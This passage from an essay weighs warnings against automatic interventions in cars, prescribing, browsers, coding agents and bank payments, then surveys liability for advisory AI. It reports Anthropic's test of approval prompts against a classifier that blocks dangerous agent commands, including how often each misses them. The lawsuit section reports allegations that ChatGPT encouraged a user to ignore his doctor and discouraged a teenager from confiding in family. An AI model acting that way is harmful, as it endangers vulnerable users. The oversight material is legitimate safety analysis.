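The comparison has several weaknesses. People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully than others. Most of the equipped cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and may have prevented some crashes. Some of the cars that only warned came from different manufacturers than the cars that braked, so other differences between the cars may explain part of the gap between 27% and 50%.

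*Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) avoided the last problem by studying a single manufacturer. Warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 17%, and warnings with braking reduced them by 43%. But the cars that braked also had longer-range sensors, which could detect vehicles about 110 metres ahead, compared with up to 60 metres for the cars that only warned. They could also brake at very low speeds, while the warning-only system worked only above 25 miles per hour. Better detection may therefore explain part of the gap.

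Some of the apparent benefit may not come from either system. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Cicchino, 2016), the first version of the IIHS comparison, estimated that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 23% and all crashes by 12%. The 12% is suspiciously high, because in the General Motors data a car ran into the vehicle ahead in only about one crash in ten. If that share is typical, preventing 23% of those crashes would reduce the total by only about 2%. The rest of the 12% probably reflects chance or differences between the drivers.

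### The newest figures

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues combined equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police reports from 13 states. They estimated that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16%, and warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 49%.

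The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. The second number depends largely on how much time the cars spend on the road. In an invented example, for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind, cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 80 times and cars with it do so 41 times. That would suggest the system prevented about 49% of the crashes in which cars would otherwise have hit the vehicle ahead.

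This method could hide a harm caused by automatic braking. If a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind may run into it. That crash would be counted as a sign that the car was on the road more, which would make automatic braking look more effective. But NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that a study using the cars' recorded mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the older method. If needless braking were causing many crashes, the mileage figure should have been clearly lower.

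Two newer studies cover 98 million vehicles. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) again found that warnings with automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%, with the reduction rising from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. In PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), the reduction was 55% for rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% for those with serious or fatal injuries. Neither study has a new figure for warnings alone, because too few recent models have warnings without automatic braking.

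Automatic action works only as well as the detector that triggers it. Automatic brakes designed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 8.5%, compared with a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes.

Automatic steering may also add little to a warning. Cars that only warned drivers about drifting out of their lane had 2% fewer single-car crashes in which the car left the road, which could be due to chance. Cars that also steered back into the lane had 5% fewer. The plausible ranges for the two figures overlap, so the data don't establish that steering helped more than warning. PARTS also knew only whether a car had the equipment, not whether the driver had turned it off. Earlier research suggests that people use lane-keeping systems less than the others, and drivers may turn off automatic protection if it annoys them.

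Automatic braking is now standard on almost all new American cars. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to install it on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A stricter legal requirement is due in September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to delay the requirement to 2031 because current systems have trouble at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. A road safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

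### Why trucks are different

In large trucks, warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 44%, about as much as warnings with automatic braking, which reduced them by 41%. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) describes the research, in which Eric Teoh compared trucks within 62 haulage companies over more than two billion miles.

This table compares the results. The last column divides the reduction from warnings alone by the reduction from warnings with braking.

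| Study | Warning alone | Warning with braking | Warning's share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, several makes of car | 27% | 50% | 54% |
| Cicchino, General Motors cars | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| Aukema and colleagues, cars and light trucks | 16% | 49% | 33% |
| IIHS, large trucks | 44% | 41% | About all of it |

Teoh hadn't expected the truck result. IIHS suggests it may reflect who drives trucks and how they drive, or differences between the systems the companies bought. Truck drivers are trained professionals, and the data came from companies enrolled in a video-based safety programme. The study didn't test this, but their drivers may have had more reason than most to respond to a warning, much as Penda's clinicians did once managers began tracking their unresolved alerts.

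Trucks with warnings alone had 22% fewer crashes overall, while trucks with braking had 12% fewer. Braking is unlikely to cancel nearly half the benefit of a warning, so the two groups of trucks may have differed in other ways. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, since the study had only about 2,000 crashes.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Mistakenly blocking a prescription can leave a patient untreated for days, whereas a car that brakes by mistake usually does so only for a moment. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect.

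The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia to the block or to standard practice. With the block, the ordering software almost completely prevented the combination. Standard practice was a call from a pharmacist, according to *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a doctor's blog post about the trial. Many people would expect this personal warning to work better than a message on a screen.

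The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Responses were successful after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57%), compared with 20 of 148 under standard practice (14%).

But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four came to harm.

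If clinicians with the block had responded as the control group did, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore led them to drop about 85 more, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the dropped orders would have caused bleeding, and how severe it would have been. The trial doesn't show this because it measured what clinicians ordered. Dropping an order was also no improvement if the doctor had good reason to prescribe both drugs and monitor the patient's blood closely.

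The board had to weigh harm to four identifiable patients against injuries the block might have prevented in people nobody could name. The first kind of harm is much easier to see. The board may have been right to stop the trial after visible delays, but its decision doesn't show that the block did more harm than good overall.

Blocks seem most tempting where clinicians ignore warnings, and clinicians ignore many. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) note in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones. Ordinary alerts are still useful, though. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing.

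Advice can also do harm when people follow it. One study in that review reported more infections after heart surgery once an advisory alert had encouraged doctors to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. Designers who choose a warning over a block because doctors can ignore it should account for the many doctors who will follow it.

### How a browser's warning changes what people do

How many people heed a warning depends heavily on its design. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) analysed responses to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most users therefore heeded these warnings, even though security warnings have a reputation for being ignored.

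The browsers differed more on another kind of warning, which appears when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. Users clicked through a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Some of that gap came from factors other than the warnings' appearance. For example, Firefox normally saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits.

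In *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt and colleagues tested the effect of design by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. This closed roughly a third of the gap between the browsers.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt and colleagues, describes a new Chrome warning meant to make people understand the danger and turn back. It failed at the first aim, but the share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers credit this rise to what they call opinionated design, which makes the safe choice the obvious one. A bright button took users back to safety, while the option to continue was less prominent and took an extra step to reach.

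The new warning protected people better, but mainly by steering those who still didn't understand the risk. It worked more like a retirement-plan default than an explanation. Its success is therefore a problem for people who defend advice because it informs users.

These browser warnings also have a safer default than a warning during a scam call, because the page stays blocked until the user clicks through. Even an excellent redesign of a scam-call warning might therefore achieve less than a redesigned browser warning.

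### Approval prompts in coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete files or expose private data, so these agents have often required the user's approval before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these approval prompts with an automatic check that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous.

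Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The published figures imply these overlaps:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
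|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People were a particularly weak backup for the check, refusing 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The missed commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

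Whether stopping those six commands is worth the trouble depends on how many harmless prompts people must read to find them. If each session had 50 prompts and each took five seconds, the 1,053 testers would spend about 73 hours on prompts, or 12 hours for each extra command stopped. That could be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's records. But dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than one per session in ordinary work, so people would spend more time on prompts for each one they stopped.

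The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' decline looks like habituation, although tiredness or growing trust in the agent could also explain it.

In everyday use, people refuse only 3% of prompts to approve individual commands. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless. But many users find the prompts tiresome enough to avoid them, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with them turned off.

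People behave very differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, but people don't approve everything an agent shows them. Users review a plan once, before the work starts, and judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Prompts about individual commands interrupt the work and often require a technical judgment. It may make sense to ask people about the plan and leave most individual commands to an automatic check.

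The experiment has important limits. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and they worked on test projects, where mistakes would do them no harm. Developers might look more carefully at a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and because it sells agents for long, unattended tasks, it benefits from finding that interruptions do little good.

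Evidence from real work points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model judged the harm, and people who used the automatic check may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

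The check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in tests on Anthropic employees' work. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a wrongful block does far less harm than it would in a hospital. Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### A rule for choosing between warning and acting

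These cases differ in how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, how often people heed warnings, and how much harm a wrongful intervention does. A simple rule combines all four. Suppose a system has detected a possible danger and can either warn the user or intervene:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if it is real and nobody prevents it.
- a is the share of warned users who act on the warning when the danger is real.
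- C is the cost of intervening when there is no danger.

If the system warns, the loss occurs only when the danger is real and the user doesn't act. The average loss is p(1 − a)L. If the system intervenes, the only cost comes from cases where there was no danger, and it averages (1 − p)C. Intervening is therefore better when

p(1 − a)L > (1 − p)C

Suppose there is a 10% chance of danger, the danger would cost the user £1,000 if nobody acts, and a wrongful intervention costs £50. If 30% of users act on a warning, warning costs an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × £1,000 = £70. Intervening costs an average of 0.9 × £50 = £45, so the system should intervene. If 60% of users act, warning costs only £40, so the system should warn. The two options cost the same when 55% of users act.

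Felt and colleagues' redesign of Chrome's warning produced an improvement about as large as the difference between 30% and 60%, so a better warning can remove the case for intervening. But if frequent prompts wear down people's attention, as they seem to have done to Anthropic's testers, a warning may no longer be enough by the afternoon, even if it was at the start of the day.

The value of p applies only to cases the system has flagged. For the hypothetical phone system that flags 90 scam calls and 999 genuine ones, p is about 8%.

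The rule makes two assumptions that are often false. It assumes that intervening averts the whole loss, but automatic brakes prevented only about half of rear-end crashes. It also assumes that false warnings cost nothing, although they take up time and may lead people to do something harmful or stop trusting later warnings. Let b be the share of the loss that intervening averts, and w the cost of a false warning. Intervening is then better when

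p(b − a)L > (1 − p)(C − w)

In the example where 30% of users act on the warning, suppose that intervening averts only 70% of the loss. The left side falls to £40 while the right side stays at £45, so the system should warn. If each false warning also costs £10, the right side falls to £36 and the system should intervene. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer, so designers should measure these numbers before relying on the rule.

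The truck results fit this version well. If drivers respond to a warning about as effectively as automatic braking would, b − a is close to zero and intervening gains almost nothing, so even modest harm from needless braking would make the warning the better choice. For cars, b − a was between about 0.2 and 0.3, so braking is worthwhile unless needless braking is common or dangerous.

The same calculation favours the automatic check over human approval for coding agents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and Anthropic's figures from testers and employees apply to the same work, then for every 10,000 commands the check would stop about 0.75 more dangerous commands than human approval would, and wrongly block 40 harmless ones. The check would be better if a dangerous command did more damage than about 53 wrongful blocks, which is less than an hour of lost time if each block wastes a minute.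 Counting the time people spend reading prompts would favour the check even more.

An average can still mislead if the people who ignore a warning are the ones with most to lose. In the example with a loss of £1,000 and 60% of users acting on the warning, the system should warn. Suppose that half of the people in real danger would lose £200 each, and 90% of them act on the warning. The other half would lose £1,800 each, and only 30% of them act, perhaps because a fraudster is coaching them over the phone. The average loss is still £1,000 and 60% still act, but the average cost of warning rises from £40 to £64. Intervening would cost £45, so it is now the better choice.

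## Who answers for the harm when the system only advised

Critics of advisory-only AI systems say that users usually bear the loss when they ignore a warning or follow bad advice, because the provider can point to its warning. Their argument depends on the law or public opinion excusing a provider because it gave the warning.

A provider that calls its system advisory can avoid rules on testing, documentation and approval. The label helps the provider much less once someone has been harmed and asks for compensation.

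### The EU's exemption for systems with little influence

The EU AI Act places extra safety duties on providers of AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk. Examples include credit scoring and sorting job applications (European Commission, *AI Act*). The duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them in July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*).

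Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making." As the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out, the provider must intend the system for at least one of these jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgment unless a person properly reviews it
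- preparing for an assessment

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan.

Software that ranks job applicants but leaves the choice to a recruiter almost certainly could not qualify for the exemption, though software that puts applications into a common format could. Most advice about whom to hire or lend to also evaluates a person, so the exemption suits clerical tools much better than advisory ones.

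Providers can't avoid a high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer. The Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), rule out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement." The law firm Freshfields explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, so if adding a reviewer exempted a system, a provider could avoid all the duties by meeting one. A reviewer's role can still support an argument that the system only does preparatory work.

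Providers classify their own systems. They must document the classification before selling the system but only have to show it to the authorities on request, so a mistake could go unnoticed until the authorities ask.

The focus on purpose also means that a general chatbot may fall outside the list if its provider doesn't offer it for any listed use, even if thousands of people ask it whether to take out a loan. In that case, a disclaimer such as "not intended as financial advice" may help the provider more with a regulator than in court, because a provider's own statements help to define the purpose.

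### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law has a more direct exemption for advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but in 2016 Congress excluded certain tools that support clinical decisions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's guidance of 29 January, lists four conditions that a tool must meet:

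- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

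The last condition resembles the critics' checking premise, because the law relaxes control only if the user can check the advice. Regulation also depends on the time frame of a prediction. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's view that professionals may be unable to review advice independently when a decision is urgent. The agency hasn't explained which decisions count as urgent.

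The American test concerns what a tool enables doctors to do, whether or not they do it. A tool could pass even if its users ignore good advice or follow bad advice without reviewing it. At Penda Health, for example, clinicians often disregarded valid alerts.

The exclusion covers advice to professionals but not to patients, and Covington notes that the new guidance still focuses on professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. That seems sensible, since a patient with a tight chest is much less able than a cardiologist to review the reasons for a recommendation.

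In practice, medical device rules may protect patients less than they appear to. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against some low-risk products that qualify. A company that builds a chest-pain app for patients could therefore face more regulation than one whose general chatbot answers the same questions.

### When people nearly always follow the advice

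Exemption from these rules doesn't decide who pays for an injury. In Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), the trial lawyer Rick Wagner argues that American courts will apply ordinary negligence law to AI advice and give little weight to the word "advisory." In his view, liability depends on whether the organisation using the system could have foreseen the harm and whether reliance on the system was a substantial factor in causing it.

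Wagner's main precedent is Colossus, a program that American insurers adopted in the late 1990s to value injury claims and recommend settlements using fixed rules. Insurers called it advisory because staff could depart from its figures, but lawsuits and investigations revealed that it often put heavy pressure on settlements. Courts looked at how much discretion the staff really had. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of the program and settled with the company.

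Wagner argues that a system assists people who understand its limits and can overrule it, but becomes a substitute for their judgment if overruling it is slow, costly or bad for their careers. In his invented example, a health insurer's software flags claims for review. Staff have heavy caseloads and must justify in writing any decision to ignore a flag. If a patient gets worse while waiting for treatment, the insurer can't defend itself just by calling the software advisory.

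Wagner specialises in personal injury cases and writes mainly about Colorado, so an insurer's lawyer might read the precedents less favourably. But the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. An applicant who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency gave only general information and said its clients made the lending decisions.

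EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, could give.

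A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), was more favorable to advisory systems. A judge had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS before sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the program's developer kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that the reports containing them included written cautions about, for example, the secrecy and studies suggesting that the scores might wrongly rate minority offenders as higher risk. The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

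So written warnings helped keep an advisory system in use. But Loomis wasn't seeking compensation from the company. The warnings were addressed to judges, while defendants bore the consequences of any error. The court required the warnings without evidence that they would change how judges used the scores.

### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the closest of these rulings to everyday consumer advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

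The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read it. The tribunal asked why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Blanchard and colleagues note that it also rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

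This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it dealt with a link to the right answer rather than a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. Such a notice might have helped the airline a little. But a link is more useful to a customer than a general disclaimer, and even the link didn't excuse the airline.

A 2025 California law bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is one version of the separate-entity argument. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that the victim was partly at fault.

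Sometimes the user answers for an AI's error. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented, treating these as failures to check. This is consistent with the Air Canada ruling, because both the lawyers and the airline had passed on false information to people who were entitled to rely on them. Consumers who ask a chatbot for their own benefit are in a different position, because nobody else is relying on them for the information.

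### Warnings and safer designs

American product law has a rule much like the safety engineers' ranking of remedies, which puts warnings last. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American case law, says that a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. A manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out a significant danger may be liable even if it warned users about the danger.

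The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in a 1998 case against the tyre maker Uniroyal Goodrich. A 16-inch tyre exploded and badly hurt a mechanic as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel, which a label on the tyre warned against. The court still upheld the verdict against the company because a safer design was available. Not every state follows this rule so closely, and an older version let sellers assume that people would read and obey warnings.

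If the same rule applied to a chatbot that recommended a dangerous drug dose, the victim could argue that the developer should have added a filter to block doses above a safe maximum. The victim would have to show that the filter was practical and would have prevented the harm. A note telling users to check with a pharmacist wouldn't by itself defeat the claim.

It is uncertain whether product liability law covers a chatbot's advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia that two people had relied on before needing liver transplants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas expressed in its chats. That ruling didn't decide whether the app was defective. Under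 this distinction, product liability seems more likely to cover a design fault such as a missing dose filter than a mistaken sentence about mushrooms.

A new EU directive partly settles this question by treating software as a product and preventing companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Information as such still isn't a product, so companies in Europe could still argue that an AI system's advice is information and falls outside the directive.

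### Who pays for a payment scam

British payment scams are a clear example of a loss moving from one party to another. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks a bank customer into sending money. The bank may warn the customer, often after software has flagged the payment, but the customer decides whether to go ahead.

From May 2019, banks that had joined a voluntary code were supposed to refund scam victims. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Authorised Push Payment Scams* (2019) explains that they could refuse if the customer had ignored a warning that met the code's standard or had no reasonable basis for thinking the payment was genuine. Customers vulnerable to the scam were supposed to get a refund anyway.

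Suppose a customer ignored a proper warning and lost £9,000. If both her bank and the fraudster's bank had broken the code, she would get £6,000 back. If only one of them had, she would get £4,500. If neither had, her bank could refuse to pay anything.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5692463* confirms that the bank had to establish that an exception applied. But banks had considerable freedom to decide what made a warning effective. In Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, the consumer group Which? cites customers who were refused refunds purely because they had ignored warnings, including cases where it seemed unfair to expect them to act differently. Which? argued that banks should first prove that their warnings worked. These refusals are the clearest evidence for the excuse premise, since the warning gave the bank a reason not to pay.

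The code still left victims better off overall. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw it, claims in *CRM Code for Authorised Push Payment fraud winds down* that the code more than trebled reimbursement rates. But results depended heavily on the bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that, before refunds became mandatory, banks returned 60% of the money lost, with a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups.

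A mandatory rule replaced the code on 7 October 2024. Banks must now refund up to £85,000 per claim, although they may deduct up to £100. They can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but the Payment Systems Regulator calls gross negligence "a very high bar."

| | Voluntary code, 2019–2024 | Mandatory rule, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ignored a warning | The bank could refuse if the warning met the code's standard | The bank can refuse only if it proves gross negligence |
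| The warning was a standard one | The code called for specific warnings, but banks interpreted this themselves | The bank can't use it to refuse a refund |
| The customer was vulnerable to the scam | The bank was supposed to pay anyway | The bank must pay even if the customer was careless |
| How the banks share the cost | It depended on which of them was at fault | The sending and receiving banks pay half each |

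The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) requires a warning to be specific to the customer, the scam and the payment, and to convey clearly how likely the bank thinks a scam is. "Boilerplate" warnings that accompany most similar payments don't count. By that standard, a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not excuse a provider.

Paying after a proper warning isn't automatically gross negligence. The bank must consider how complex the scam was, whether the fraudster had manipulated the customer, and whether the bank itself should have stopped the payment. Customers only have to take a warning into account before deciding. Someone who thinks about it and still pays because the fraudster has a convincing answer has arguably done that.

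*Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticised the standard for requiring too little care from customers. If people know the bank will pay, they might stop being careful.

So far, there is little sign that refunds make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, to March 2026, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. They rejected 3% of all claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and the rate has recently fallen to about 2%. The rate is low mostly because the bar for rejecting a claim on these grounds is high, so it isn't good evidence of how careful people are. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the level of fraud. Only 24% of consumers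 had heard of the policy, so most could not have become careless because of it.

The 88% overstates the protection because it leaves out claims that didn't qualify. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, for example, are usually outside the rule. Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses from these scams in the first year. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94%, although some of that gap comes from how they recorded claims. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to open a consultation on these inconsistencies in December 2026.

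Making banks pay also seems to have prevented fraud. The value of these scams was about 21% lower after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the most fraud before the rule had the largest reductions. One firm that hadn't joined the voluntary code said the rule led its chief executive to review its defences, and it then began holding risky payments and using new fraud-detection models. Banks' total refund bill didn't rise, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

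A disclosure policy introduced a year earlier achieved much less. The regulator began publishing each large banking group's fraud and refund figures in October 2023. Banks compared their figures with competitors', but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed banks' fraud prevention or refunds, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

The estimated benefit is uncertain. The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluation also covers only the first year, so it misses investment scams that victims discover later. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Over roughly the same period, losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule led fraudsters to switch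 to these payments, the rise could cancel the whole net benefit. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the estimate is too low.

### Laws that require AI labels

Some laws require companies to disclose information rather than deciding who bears the loss. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the article is now in effect while penalties for high-risk systems are on hold. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies that make or use AI must also label content that looks authentic but isn't. Both duties began on 2 August 2026.

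In December 2026, a company selling credit-scoring AI in the EU doesn't yet have to meet the AI Act's duty to reduce risks through design, but a chatbot provider must already identify its product as AI. Article 50 of the Act doesn't require the provider to say that answers may be wrong.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support, and excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it is time for a break.

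Besides reminders, the law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report on it to the state every year. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties add to those under other laws, so an operator can't answer a negligence claim just by showing that it displayed the reminders. The reminders are more likely to matter in court when they are missing, because their absence could give a victim another reason to sue.

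### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit against OpenAI by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, instructed him on doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says that he was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, and that the advice broke California law.

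These are allegations. Even if the conversations took place as he describes, the timing doesn't prove that they caused his illness. A disclaimer could help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT never posed as a doctor. It may help less against a claim of unlicensed practice, because admitting to having no licence doesn't usually make it legal to prescribe drugs without one.

An earlier case gives a clearer picture of how OpenAI uses such messages in its defence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and made several arguments based on what it had told users:

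- ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.
- OpenAI's terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.
- Users had agreed that they used ChatGPT at their own risk and wouldn't rely on it as their only source of truth.

On protection, the first argument is the strongest because the messages responded to a specific danger. But the parents can ask why the system continued the conversation if it had detected that danger more than 100 times. The age rule is a weaker defence if the company knew that many teenagers ignored it. Courts are generally reluctant to let a company use its terms to avoid responsibility for serious injury, and a contract with a child is especially easy to challenge.

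A warning can still reduce what a company pays. Wagner explains that Colorado courts cut compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, and award nothing if that share equals or exceeds the defendants'. If a user loses $100,000 after ignoring a clear warning, the company pays $70,000 if the jury puts 30% of the fault on the user, and nothing if it puts 50% there. Colorado courts also enforce some agreements in which customers give up the right to sue, but they examine these agreements closely and don't let them protect wilful misconduct. Wagner expects courts to ask whether a user's consent was based on a meaningful description of the system's role or on boilerplate.

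### How often a warning excuses the provider

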